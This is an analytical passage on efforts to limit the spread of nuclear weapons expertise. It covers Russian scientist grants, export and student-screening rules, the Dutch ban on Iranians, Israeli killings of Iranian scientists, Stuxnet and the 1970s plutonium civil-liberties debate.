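The best evidence comes from a survey. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, found that about a fifth of the Russian scientists they questioned would consider working in a "rogue" state. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, gives the details. The survey covered more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty institutes, and the states in question were Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Syria. Among scientists who had received Western grants, 12% would consider moving to one of them, compared with 25% of the others. (Half the sample had received grants, so these shares average 18.5%. The summary's overall figure of 21% presumably comes from a slightly different calculation.)

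If the grants caused the whole difference, they changed the mind of about one recipient in eight. By early 2001 the United States had spent $134 million on projects that employed 9,700 senior scientists, or about $14,000 each. The cost was therefore a little over $100,000 for each scientist who lost interest in moving. That is very cheap if the scientist would otherwise have moved and been useful there.

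The true effect was probably smaller. Scientists who applied for Western grants may already have been less willing to work for Iran, and reviewers chose the more capable applicants, who had better prospects at home. Scientists who said they would consider a job also might not have taken one. The ministry that ran Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories would not let the researchers in, so the results may not hold for the people who knew how to design a bomb. The programme that the survey was evaluating also paid for it.

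Some of the grant money also went to people who posed little risk. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined a similar US Energy Department program, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. In 97 projects with complete payment records, 3,472 of the 6,453 participants (54%) claimed no weapons experience, and they received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid. At least 972 participants were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, although Congress had not funded the program for that purpose.

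The 54% is only a rough guide to how much the department wasted, because the auditors did not choose the projects at random and participants described their own backgrounds. Some may have exaggerated to qualify. Others may have kept quiet, since three American laboratory officials thought that Russian law forbade asking about their backgrounds. The department later extended the scheme to Libya, where 97% of the money it had spent by May 2007 went to American laboratories for management and oversight.

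Russian experts might also have stayed for other reasons. Lee reports that by 2002 the average salary at Russian nuclear research sites was $209 a month, above the national average of $146. The security service had also tightened its control over the closed nuclear cities. Lee considers it an open question whether the American programmes prevented any expertise from leaving.

At least one weapons expert seems to have gone to Iran. The IAEA reported in 2011 that it had strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran with its work on explosives from about 1996 to 2002. A member state had told the agency that the expert had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. Officially, he was in Iran to help make tiny industrial diamonds.

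Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, suggests the Soviet case as a model for dealing with the expertise that survives when a country loses its nuclear programme. In that case, the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) paid former Soviet weapons scientists through grants. Paying scientists is the fairest approach because nobody has to accept a grant, but it would be hard to copy in a country like Iran. The ISTC could fund only projects that the scientists' own government approved, and in the 1990s Russia wanted the money. Russia hosted the centre until 2015, when it moved to Kazakhstan.

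### Forbidding experts to share what they know

Under the US "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An engineer in Massachusetts would therefore need an export licence to teach a Pakistani colleague to make triggered spark gaps. The rule exempts permanent residents and refugees, and it does not cover published information or most basic research.

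Another American rule, Part 810, requires American experts to get the Energy Department's permission before helping foreign nuclear programmes, even if they share only their knowledge. The department has given general permission for most civilian work in friendly countries, but an expert who wants to assist China has to apply. In 2017 a court sentenced the nuclear engineer Allen Ho to two years in prison for recruiting American experts to help a Chinese state power company without permission.

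These rules barely affect the general public, but they are hard to enforce. No official monitors conversations in a laboratory the way a customs officer can inspect a crate of spark gaps, so employers have to apply the deemed export rule themselves, which means asking staff about their citizenship.

Russia can keep its nuclear experts at home. Since 1996, its law has allowed the government to refuse foreign travel, for five years or more, to people who have had access to state secrets. The restriction is severe, but most of the scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey approved of limits on weapons researchers' right to work abroad.

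### Screening foreign students

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* examines where new nuclear states found their workforce, if they were not hiring unemployed Soviet weapons designers. Foreign universities are one possible source. Parrish and Robinson (2000) observed that the brain drain from the former Soviet Union increasingly consisted of training foreigners there. In July 1998, Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

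When a student applies for an American visa to study a sensitive subject, the consulate can ask Washington for a security review. In spring 2003 these reviews took 67 days on average, long enough for a student to miss the start of term. By late 2004 the government had cut the average to about two weeks. Since 2012 American law has also denied visas to Iranians who want to study for a career in Iran's nuclear or energy industries.

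Britain introduced its Academic Technology Approval Scheme for foreign postgraduates in 2007 and extended it to researchers in 2021. Applicants in listed subjects must get a certificate from the Foreign Office before applying for a visa. They describe their planned research and give details of past studies, funding and referees, and officials decide whether the risk is acceptable. The scheme assesses applicants individually, but nationality determines who has to apply. Citizens of the European Union and a few other countries, including the United States and Japan, are exempt.

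### The Dutch ban on Iranians

The Netherlands, where Khan had copied his centrifuge drawings, went further. In December 2006 UN Security Council Resolution 1737 called on governments to prevent specialised teaching of Iranian nationals that would help Iran's sensitive nuclear work. The Dutch could already refuse a visa to an Iranian who wanted to study nuclear physics, but judges were more likely to overturn a refusal in mathematics or chemistry. Slegers's *How to keep out foreign researchers?* quotes an American embassy report in which a Dutch official complained that "zealous" professors helped rejected students appeal. The official also said that the intelligence services lacked the staff to keep track of Iranian students after they arrived.

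Two ministers then asked universities to show great restraint in admitting Iranians, although the government had not yet established a legal basis for this. The universities of Twente and Eindhoven promptly decided to exclude all Iranian students.

A formal rule followed in July 2008. According to the website Kernenergie in Nederland, it barred Iranian nationals from five nuclear sites, including Urenco's, and from parts of some master's courses. Iranians could take those courses only if the education minister granted an exemption.

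The rule also applied to Iranians who were Dutch citizens. Nasser Kalantar, who has both passports, had worked as a nuclear physicist in Groningen since 1993. He could no longer attend meetings at nuclear sites such as Petten, according to UKrant's *Kalantar is waiting for the apology*. American deemed export rules go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so they would probably have treated him as Dutch.

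Kalantar and two others sued the government and won three times. In February 2010 a court in The Hague found no objective and reasonable justification for treating Iranians differently. DutchNews' *Iranian students face discrimination* (2010) cited a broadcaster's report that no other country had such a ban. An appeal court upheld the ruling. The government argued that it could not carry out the UN resolution without singling out Iranians. In December 2012 the Supreme Court found this unconvincing because other countries had done so, according to DutchNews' *Ban on Iranian students is discriminatory, says supreme court* (2012).

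The government's position had some basis, since the resolution itself mentioned Iranian nationals. But nationality was a poor guide to who would help Iran. The people who sold Iran its centrifuge technology were mostly Pakistanis and Europeans, and the Dutch rule would not have stopped any of them.

### A rule for everybody

In October 2013 the Dutch government rewrote the rule so that everyone, including Dutch citizens, needed an exemption to study certain subjects beyond a bachelor's degree. The list in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2013) had six entries, all at Delft, ranging from reactor physics to a student rocket project. The new rule was much fairer, and it affected few people because the list was so short.

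A later scheme formally covered all nationalities but still kept Iranians out. In March 2019 the Dutch foreign minister announced on television that the government would screen Iranian students because of Iran's missile programme. After a human rights group protested, he said that officials would assess students of all nationalities. Slegers reports that Iranian researchers then waited more than nine months for a decision, and some lost their contracts while waiting. Several research leaders at Delft, Twente and Eindhoven stopped hiring Iranians because they could not leave posts empty for that long. The minister had said he had no reason to believe any sensitive knowledge had already leaked to Iran.

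The nuclear rule had lapsed under the 2015 deal with Iran, and the government revived it in March 2026 after UN sanctions returned. It again applies to all nationalities, but Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken van 26 februari 2026* (2026) has a much broader list, including advanced physics, advanced materials science and advanced computer simulation. The new list would probably cover Khan's subject, metallurgy, which the 2013 list would have missed, along with the work of many people who study metals for ordinary reasons. But Khan learned the most important secrets at work, after leaving university.

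The Dutch government also wanted a general law against leaks of sensitive knowledge. Its *Screening for researchers wishing to handle sensitive knowledge* (2025) estimated that the law would require about 8,000 screenings a year. Delta, Delft's university newspaper, put the government's running costs at €15.3 million, or about €1,900 per screening if that figure is annual. The Dutch academy of sciences (KNAW) called the plan too imprecise and virtually impossible to carry out.

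In June 2026 the responsible Dutch minister dropped the broad version of the screening plan. The government's *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026) explains that the plan might have led to far more screenings than necessary and that too few experts were available to judge which research was sensitive. The coalition had wanted to screen only people from outside the EU, but the minister considered this legally untenable. The government is now studying a narrower scheme.

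It is hard to tell whether any of this screening has slowed a weapons programme. A count of refusals would not show this, because officials cannot know what a rejected student would have done, and the student can often learn the same subject elsewhere.

### Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood

In August 2001 the retired Pakistani nuclear engineer Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and a colleague, Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. Mahmood had worked on Pakistan's enrichment project before Khan took it over, and later helped build the reactor at Khushab that makes plutonium for weapons. He left Pakistan's atomic energy commission in 1999 and founded a charity that worked in Afghanistan under the Taliban.

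George Tenet wrote in his memoirs that visitors told bin Laden the hardest part of making a bomb was getting the fissile material. Bin Laden asked what he should do if he already had some, though as far as anyone knows he had none.

Pakistan detained both men that October, questioned them and later released them without charge. Officials said neither knew how to build a weapon. This is plausible, because Mahmood's experience was in producing fissile material. The UN froze the men's assets in December.

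Mahmood would have been difficult to stop by peaceful means. He seems to have acted from religious conviction, so a research grant would probably not have dissuaded him. Student screening would have come decades too late, and American rules about sharing knowledge did not apply to him. Pakistan could have kept watching him after he retired. It had some warning, because he had reportedly argued that Pakistan should produce fissile material for other Muslim countries as well.

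The scarcity of fissile material made the meeting much less dangerous. Mahmood knew how to produce plutonium, but al-Qaeda had no prospect of building the plants for it. If bin Laden had really had enough HEU for a bomb, he would have needed a weapons designer instead.

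## Assassination and sabotage against Iran's nuclear programme

Pakistan questioned Mahmood and let him go home. Israel, by contrast, has killed around two dozen Iranian nuclear experts since 2010, openly since June 2025 and very probably in secret before that.

Plans to target nuclear scientists predate the first atomic bomb. *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (Tobey, 2012) reports that in 1942 the physicist Victor Weisskopf proposed kidnapping Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist. By December 1944, killing him had become an option. Moe Berg, an American intelligence officer, attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich with a pistol in his pocket and orders to put him out of action if a German bomb seemed close. Heisenberg gave no sign that it was, and Berg left him alone. Germany was in fact nowhere near a bomb, so killing Heisenberg would have served no purpose.

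Two political scientists have collected nearly 100 cases of governments targeting scientists between 1944 and 2025, according to Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*. The cases include captures and threats as well as killings. Since 1950, the most frequent targets have worked for Egypt, Iraq and Iran.

### The killings of 2010 to 2012

On 12 January 2010 a remote-controlled bomb on a motorbike killed Masoud Alimohammadi, a physics professor in Tehran. On 29 November two more bombs killed Majid Shahriari, a nuclear engineer, and wounded the physicist Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani. Gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad, an electrical engineer, in July 2011. In January 2012 a magnetic bomb stuck to a car killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant. Some lists also include Ardeshir Hassanpour, who died in 2007, reportedly of gas poisoning,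 but his death may have been an accident.

Iran blamed Israel, the United States and Britain, and all three denied it. Most outside observers think Israel was responsible. In February 2012 unnamed American officials told NBC News that the People's Mujahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had carried out the killings with Israeli training and money. The group denied this.

The evidence from Iranian courts is much less reliable. Majid Jamali Fashi confessed on television to killing Alimohammadi for Israel, and Iran hanged him in May 2012. Maziar Ebrahimi made a similar televised confession that year, but Iran later released him. In 2019 he told the BBC that interrogators had tortured him until he confessed.

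It was also unclear at first whether the victims were involved in weapons work. Iranian officials and Alimohammadi's colleagues insisted that he had no part in the nuclear programme, according to Middle East Eye's *Five scientists in 10 years*. But in 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive from a Tehran warehouse. It included records of 2003 meetings about Amad, Iran's secret weapons project. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* identifies Alimohammadi as the "Masoud" who told one meeting that neutron research "needs to be concealed". Iran calls the archive a forgery. If it is genuine, as most Western experts believe, his colleagues either didn't know about his secret work or were protecting him.

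### Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

Mohsen Fakhrizadeh led Amad and later founded its successor, the defence research organisation SPND. When Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented the stolen archive in 2018, he named Fakhrizadeh and told the audience to remember the name.

On 27 November 2020 Fakhrizadeh died in an attack on his car near Tehran. According to Georgia Tech, the weapon was a remotely operated machine gun that the attackers had smuggled into Iran. *The New York Times* reported in 2021, citing American, Israeli and Iranian officials, that an Israeli team had fired it by satellite link from outside the country.

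Within hours of the attack, Iran's foreign minister spoke of "serious indications of an Israeli role", according to AFP's *Israel accused, as Iranian nuclear scientists killed* (2020). Israel did not claim responsibility, but The Soufan Center noted that the attack fitted a pattern of operations attributed to Israeli intelligence. The case against Israel is strong, though it rests largely on this pattern and on statements by unnamed officials.

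The motive may have been partly diplomatic. In *Why Was Iran's Top Nuclear Scientist Assassinated?*, Perkovich (2020) argued that Fakhrizadeh's killing was meant to cause trouble between Iran and the incoming Biden administration more than to prevent a bomb. Biden wanted to return to the 2015 nuclear deal, and Fakhrizadeh's main weapons project had been suspended for years, so the timing supports this argument. But Israel had been interested in Fakhrizadeh long before Biden won the election.

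### June 2025

Israel publicly claimed the next killings. The day after it began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, its military announced that it had killed nine senior scientists and experts (IDF, 2025), and it later listed eleven.

Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack on Iran's nuclear know-how* gave a higher figure during the war, and the Institute for Science and International Security later identified 19 people. The institute found no clear link to weapons work for the eight not on the Israeli list. One of them was the wife of a scientist on the list, and another was an artificial intelligence expert who may have died only because a neighbouring building exploded. The 11 people on the list are therefore the safest count of scientists whom Israel deliberately killed.

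Little is public about how Israel chose its targets. An Israeli account in TWZ's *Top Iranian Nuclear Scientists Killed By Secret Israeli Weapon* dates the decision to November 2024. The stolen archive must have been useful, since nine of the eleven had worked on Amad. Abbasi-Davani, one of them, had been on the UN sanctions list since 2007 and complained in 2011 that sanctions documents gave scientists' names and addresses. Nobody has shown that his killers needed the list, but anyone can read the names that officials publish to freeze bank accounts.

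Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, an explosives expert, survived the first day's attack, which killed his 17-year-old son. He hid at his father-in-law's house, where an Israeli strike killed him hours before the ceasefire, according to Ynet's *'Iran's atomic bomb hope'*. A local official cited by Airwars said the strike killed nine people, injured 33 and destroyed four homes.

### The 2026 campaign

Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026. The IDF said it had killed Hossein Jabal Amelian, the head of SPND, and his predecessor Reza Mozaffari-Nia. On 24 March Netanyahu said Israel had killed two more nuclear scientists in recent days, according to DefenseMirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026).

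Four days later an airstrike killed SPND's head of research, Ali Fouladvand, along with members of his family. An attack in June 2025 had already killed his wife, according to Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026).

Israel also seems to have targeted much more junior people. In *Before winding down the war*, Salem and Shalev describe the funeral of Mohammad Reza Kia, whose mother said he had died in an attack. They could find little about him except that he had been a doctoral student in nuclear engineering and had written a few papers. An Israeli security source told them that the targets included laboratory workers and "the ranks that could replace them". There is no reliable total for the 2026 campaign.

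### Stuxnet

Israel and the United States also attacked Iran's centrifuges at Natanz with Stuxnet, a computer worm that a Belarusian security company discovered in June 2010. The worm spread through Windows computers but did damage only when it reached the particular industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges.

Security researchers who analysed Stuxnet's code found that it changed the frequency of the electricity driving the centrifuge motors, and therefore the speed of the rotors. It raised the frequency from the normal level of about 1,064 hertz to 1,410 hertz for fifteen minutes, close to the speed at which an aluminium rotor breaks. About four weeks later it cut the frequency to 2 hertz for fifty minutes, then restored it. An earlier version closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while showing operators recordings of normal readings.

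In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed about 1,000 of the nearly 9,000 centrifuges installed at Natanz. Albright and his colleagues thought Stuxnet was the likely cause, although this model also often broke down on its own. On 29 November 2010, the day of the attacks on Shahriari and Abbasi-Davani, Iran's president admitted that malicious software had caused problems in a limited number of machines.

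The plant recovered quickly. IAEA figures imply that Natanz produced about 80 kg of low-enriched uranium gas a month in the year before November 2009 and about 120 kg a month in the year after. Production might have risen faster without Stuxnet, because Iran used up spare machines that it could otherwise have added. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials believed they had delayed Iran by eighteen months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, who examined the inspection data for the *RUSI Journal* in 2013, thought the effect was much smaller, which fits the output figures better.

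The same newspaper report described Stuxnet as a joint American and Israeli operation, but neither government has officially confirmed this. Although Stuxnet attacked machines, it relied on recruiting people. Natanz was not connected to the internet, and the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that Dutch intelligence had recruited an engineer who helped get the worm inside.

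### Explosions at Natanz

On 2 July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Iran called the explosion sabotage and said it would slow the centrifuges' development. Unnamed officials told journalists that Israel had planted a bomb. A previously unknown group of supposed Iranian dissidents claimed responsibility, but the claim may have been meant to mislead.

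On 11 April 2021 another explosion cut the power to the underground enrichment plant, and the outage damaged many centrifuges. Six weeks later about 20 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) were running, down from around 35 before the explosion. Israeli media attributed the attack to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Iran named an Iranian suspect, who it said had already fled the country.

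Two days after the power failure, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60% for the first time, and it began within the week. In June an attack on a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj damaged the IAEA's cameras there, and Iran did not let the agency replace them until December. Iran lost some equipment in the attack, but outsiders also knew less about how many centrifuges it was building.

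### How killing scientists might slow a programme

The simplest way assassination can set back a nuclear programme is by removing skill that nobody else has. The Institute for Science and International Security makes the best case that Iran's losses in June 2025 were serious. Six of the eleven men on the Israeli list knew how to use explosives in a weapon, and four were experts in neutron initiators, which start the chain reaction at the right moment. Six had been senior managers at SPND. The institute argues that in such a secret programme, perhaps only a few people knew how all the parts fitted together. Israel also destroyed a copy of the programme's archive.

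But the eleven were 60 years old on average, and ten had worked at universities, so they had had decades to train successors. The records from 2003 also suggest that Amad's leaders had prepared for the loss of knowledge. Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, whom Israel killed in 2025, wanted staff to document all their past work, and Alimohammadi wanted to keep good people in related research. Documents cannot convey tacit knowledge, but former students and colleagues would have some of it.

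Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, told Arab News that Iran had substitutes "in maybe the next league down" who would "get the job done eventually". His view seems more plausible than the Israeli or Iranian government's public line. The IDF called the killings a significant blow to Iran's ability to acquire weapons of mass destruction, and Agahi reports that Israel's ambassador to France made a similar argument about Iran's ability to rebuild. An Iranian official boasted that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead, but the president of the university that lost five of them admitted that filling the gap would take time.

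Tobey raised a different objection in 2012: an attacker has to know whose skills a programme will need next. A physicist who was essential at the start may matter less later than an engineer or a technician. Attackers tend to know the famous names, and even the Americans who had studied with Heisenberg overestimated his role in the German project.

Killings might also frighten people away from weapons work. During the 2025 war, Israel used social media to threaten a much larger group of scientists and offered rewards to informants. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, told Fox News that fear could make the successors less willing to take part. This may be the most important effect, but it is the hardest to check because scientists who move to another field, such as medical physics, will not announce why. Abbasi-Davani, at least, was not deterred. He became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation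 in 2011, the year after the bomb wounded him, and later said on television that he would work on nuclear weapons if asked.

Scientists who fear for their lives have to spend time on security, but Tobey thought this would backfire because a more careful programme is harder to spy on. So far he seems to have been wrong about Israel's spies, who stole the archive, reached Fakhrizadeh and knew where the scientists were sleeping in June 2025. But he correctly warned that a government could use the killings to justify hiding its experts' names from the IAEA and reducing cooperation.

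Israel's later targets are good evidence that Iran replaced at least some of its losses. Nine months after killing the leading scientists, Israel killed more scientists and bombed Min-Zadayi, a previously unknown complex near Tehran. According to Iran International's *US and Israeli strikes hit Iran sites tied to nuclear weapon work* (2026), the Institute for Science and International Security suspected that Iran had been rebuilding its weapons work there. A second round of killings might still harm the programme more than the first if the replacements were less experienced and fewer people could succeed them.

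### The law of December 2020

Four days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering the government to produce at least 120 kg a year of uranium enriched to 20%, above the 3.67% limit in the 2015 deal. The law also required at least 1,000 more advanced centrifuges. If Iran did not get sanctions relief within two months, the government had to stop applying the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider access. President Hassan Rouhani's government opposed the law as harmful to diplomacy but carried it out. Enrichment to 20% began in January 2021, and the wider inspections ended in February.

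The killing was only one cause of this. Members of parliament had already been working on the bill, and Iran's main grievance was that the United States had left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. But the killing helped the bill's supporters pass it quickly, over the government's objections.

Israel's attacks affected Iran's stock of enriched uranium much more than they could plausibly have affected its skills. Iran had no uranium enriched to 60% before the second Natanz explosion, and by June 2025 it had 440.9 kg. The attacks were only one reason for this increase, but they failed to prevent it, and enriched uranium is the hardest ingredient of a weapon to get. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Four ways the killing of Iran's nuclear scientist will undercut US national security* (2020) had predicted that Fakhrizadeh's death would not set the programme back and might eventually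 strengthen it.

Attackers also have to expect retaliation. In February 2012, a month after Roshan's death, a magnetic bomb on an Israeli diplomatic car in New Delhi wounded a diplomat's wife. Israel blamed Iran, which denied it. In October 2024 Israel said it had arrested seven people whom Iran had recruited to murder an Israeli nuclear scientist and other people. An Iranian missile hit the Weizmann Institute, one of Israel's main research centres, two days into the June 2025 war.

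### What expertise Iran still had in late 2026

In May 2026 American intelligence still thought Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon, according to Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026). This was the same estimate as in the summer of 2025, so the second campaign and its killings had not changed it. But Albright said the deaths had added significant uncertainty about whether Iran could build a working bomb, according to the Miami Herald. The two views are compatible because an estimate of the fastest possible time does not measure how likely the attempt is to fail.

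In November Ephraim Asculai, who had worked for Israel's atomic energy commission for more than forty years, said that Iran had "all the personnel required and all the knowledge" (Cohen, *The threat from Isfahan*, 2026). He thought the attacks might have gained only two or three years. In August Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations said that the capability was "largely still there" (Ynet, *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*, 2026).

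Iran may also need fewer of its lost skills than the list of victims suggests. Many of the dead were experts in implosion, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear material from all sides. A gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, requires more uranium but much less expertise. The French-based researcher Nicole Grajewski told Salem and Shalev that Iran's stock and existing knowledge would be enough for one. She thought Iran could build a weapon within one to two years if the war stopped. A state with plenty of highly enriched uranium can therefore use some of it to make up for missing experts, but experts can't make up for missing uranium.

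The attacks may have increased Iran's desire for a bomb. Sima Shine, a former head of research at Mossad, said in July that the dominant voices in Iran now considered nuclear weapons necessary, according to Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program disappear* (2026). She added that Iran might still decide against building them. No one can separate the effect of killing scientists from that of the bombing, the sanctions and the killing of Iran's supreme leader on the first day of the 2026 war.

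The killings probably made it slower and riskier for Iran to design a sophisticated weapon. They are unlikely to have delayed a simple one by much, and they did not remove the uranium.

### Are nuclear scientists civilians?

Whether killing a scientist is legal depends first on whether there is a war. In peacetime a government may kill someone only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. A physicist on the way to work poses no such threat, so the killings of 2010 to 2012 are very hard to defend legally. Tobey added, without defending such behaviour, that a government which fears annihilation will probably ignore the law.

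In war, soldiers are lawful targets even when asleep, but civilians are protected "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The words come from a 1977 treaty that neither Israel nor Iran has ratified, though Israel's Supreme Court accepts the rule as customary law.

Some of the victims may have counted as soldiers. Fakhrizadeh belonged to the Revolutionary Guards, part of Iran's armed forces, according to RFE/RL's *The Black List*. That would have made him a lawful target in an open war, but there was none when he was killed in November 2020. Most of the men killed in June 2025 were professors, and working for a defence ministry does not make someone a soldier.

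The dispute is therefore mostly about what counts as taking a direct part in the fighting. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, designing weapons is normally too remote from the fighting to count. Some of the experts it consulted doubted whether this held in extreme cases, such as that of nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War. Israel's defenders can reasonably say that Iran's scientists are the same case. But Iran had no bomb and had not clearly decided to build one. The IAEA's director general said during the 2025 war that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*.

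Even if a scientist is a lawful target, the attacker must not cause civilian deaths that are excessive compared with the military advantage. The legality of a strike therefore depends partly on how much killing the scientist sets back the nuclear programme. Israel has some case for a strike that reportedly killed nine people if Sedighi Saber was irreplaceable, but almost none if a colleague could take over his work within a few months.

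The moral argument for the killings is that bombs cannot destroy knowledge, as the American Foreign Policy Council points out, and that a few deaths are better than a war or a destroyed city. This was more persuasive in 2010, when the killings might have been a substitute for war, than in 2025 and 2026, when they were part of one. Hecker and Milani object in *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists* that Iranian nuclear scientists face threats for working in their field, and that Iran's government has imprisoned some of them. A scientist who cannot safely refuse an assignment is less responsible for it than the officials who ordered it, but may be easier to kill. And if designing nuclear weapons makes a person a fair target, the staff of Los Alamos and of Israel's laboratories are fair targets too.

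### Iran's hunt for informants

Iran has reacted by watching its own people more closely, beginning with the scientists. Shahram Amiri, a nuclear scientist, went to the United States in 2009. He returned the next year, saying the CIA had kidnapped him, while American officials said he had been a paid informant. Iran hanged him in 2016. In 2017 a court sentenced Ahmadreza Djalali, a Swedish-Iranian specialist in disaster medicine, to death for allegedly helping Israel identify nuclear scientists. He denies the charge and says his confession was forced.

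In August 2025 Iran hanged Rouzbeh Vadi, who had a doctorate in reactor engineering, for allegedly giving Israel information about a scientist killed in the June war. Some of the people Iran has accused must have been real informants, because Israel could hardly have located so many people without help from inside the country. But Ebrahimi's false confession shows that an Iranian conviction is weak evidence that a particular person was an informant.

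The search has also spread far beyond nuclear staff. Iranian police said they had arrested about 21,000 suspects during the twelve-day war in June 2025, after asking the public to report anything suspicious. Only about 260 of them were suspected of spying. In October a new law extended the death penalty for helping Israel or the United States, and made it a crime to use unlicensed satellite internet services such as Starlink.

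## The 1970s dispute over plutonium fuel and civil liberties

Iran's search for informants spread from nuclear staff to the general public during a war. In the 1970s, some American and British critics feared that democracies would similarly extend surveillance from nuclear staff to the general public in peacetime if power companies began using plutonium as an ordinary fuel.

### Plutonium recycling

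The uranium fuel in most power reactors is no use for a bomb, but a large reactor makes about 200 to 250 kg of plutonium a year, according to *The Plutonium Decision* (Speth, Tamplin and Cochran, 1974). This plutonium is very hard to steal while it stays in the used fuel, which is so radioactive that anyone handling it needs heavy shielding.

Plutonium recycling removes that protection. A reprocessing plant separates the plutonium, and another plant mixes it with uranium to make "mixed oxide" fuel for ordinary power stations. Separated plutonium is dangerous to inhale but gives off little penetrating radiation, so one person can carry enough for a bomb in a light, airtight container. Under the American plans, companies would have stored and processed the plutonium and sent it to each other by road, and a thief could have stolen it at any stage.

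The US Atomic Energy Commission proposed in 1974 to license this trade. It also planned to introduce fast breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they use, in the mid-1980s. Speth and colleagues, who opposed the plan on behalf of the Natural Resources Defense Council, wrote that commercial reactors could yield about 1,700 tons of plutonium by 2000.

### How Ayres got from accounting to martial law

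Ayres (1975) began *Policing Plutonium*, a law-review article published at Harvard, with plutonium accounting. The commission tolerated an error of 0.5% in a plant's plutonium balance, and Ayres thought a careful employee could collect enough for a bomb without exceeding it. In *The Non-State Adversary*, the Office of Technology Assessment (1977) reprinted an official projection that 507 reactors would be running by 2000. Those reactors would have made at least 100 tonnes of plutonium a year, so an error of 0.5% would have amounted to at least 500 kg, or more than sixty significant quantities. That amount would have been spread over about a dozen plants, so no single thief could have taken it all.

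If plutonium accounting could not detect theft, employers would have to find out which workers might steal. Congress had already authorised the commission in 1974 to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people who handled plutonium. Ayres expected judges to let the commission treat these civilians much like soldiers, because no judge would want to reinstate a worker who then stole enough plutonium for a bomb.

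Outsiders might also try to steal plutonium. Advisers to the commission had recommended preparing for an attack by fifteen trained men, up to three of them insiders. They wanted the FBI, the CIA and other agencies to infiltrate groups that might attempt such an attack. Ayres doubted that the courts would do much to restrain this. Judges had refused none of the 816 applications for wiretaps in 1971 and only five of 860 in 1972. (Those figures may partly mean that investigators applied only when they had a good case.)

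The most alarming part of the article describes what would follow a theft. Plutonium in a closed container is about as hard to find as gold or heroin, so the police would have to search buildings one by one. In 1967 the Supreme Court had allowed safety inspectors to get warrants for whole areas without evidence against each household, and Ayres thought the same reasoning would let police search a city. If the thieves threatened to set off a bomb, the government might add curfews, military detention and martial law.

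Ayres concluded that nobody could protect civil liberties once plutonium was missing, so the government had to consider them before it licensed plutonium recycling. He wanted the commission to publish an assessment of how recycling would affect civil liberties, as it already had to do for environmental effects.

Some steps in this argument are much stronger than others. The need to vet workers follows almost directly from the limits of accounting. The need to watch outsiders depends on how easy the plutonium is to steal, and Ayres himself mentioned two ways to make theft harder. Companies could mix the plutonium with something more radioactive, or build the plants and reactors next to each other so that it never had to travel. Both would cost money but would not invade anyone's privacy. A city search would happen only after a theft, and a warhead stolen from the army would lead to the same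 search. Recycling would have made such an emergency more likely, but the risk already existed.

John Barton, a law professor at Stanford, made similar predictions that year in a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Nuclear Power and the Security Imperative* (Diamond, 1981) describes his scenario, in which troops with tanks and helicopters would occupy entire regions after a theft and search houses without warrants. The authorities might also detain dissidents as "capable of fashioning the material into an explosive device". A physicist with unpopular opinions could therefore be detained for his knowledge, even with no evidence that he had taken part in the theft.

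Speth and colleagues argued that plutonium security would have to be practically infallible, and that nothing in the record of human institutions suggested it could be. New York's police, for example, had lost heroin they had confiscated. The three authors thought living with plutonium would require "a more intimidated society with greatly reduced freedoms".

But their own evidence shows that plants in the early 1970s had too little security, so the danger of plutonium did not automatically lead to strict protection, let alone a police state. Government auditors found that at some plants they could reach portable amounts of bomb material in less than a minute with the simplest tools. When the commission proposed stricter rules in 1973, companies complained that they were excessive.

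### The Flowers report

The same warning was harder to dismiss when it came from Brian Flowers, a physicist who had worked on British nuclear weapons and supported nuclear power. He chaired the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, whose report, *Nuclear Power and the Environment* (Flowers, 1976), said that an effective security organisation "could not be merely passive" and would have to infiltrate dangerous groups. It would also have to monitor nuclear employees and members of the public, perhaps on a much larger scale than national security otherwise required.

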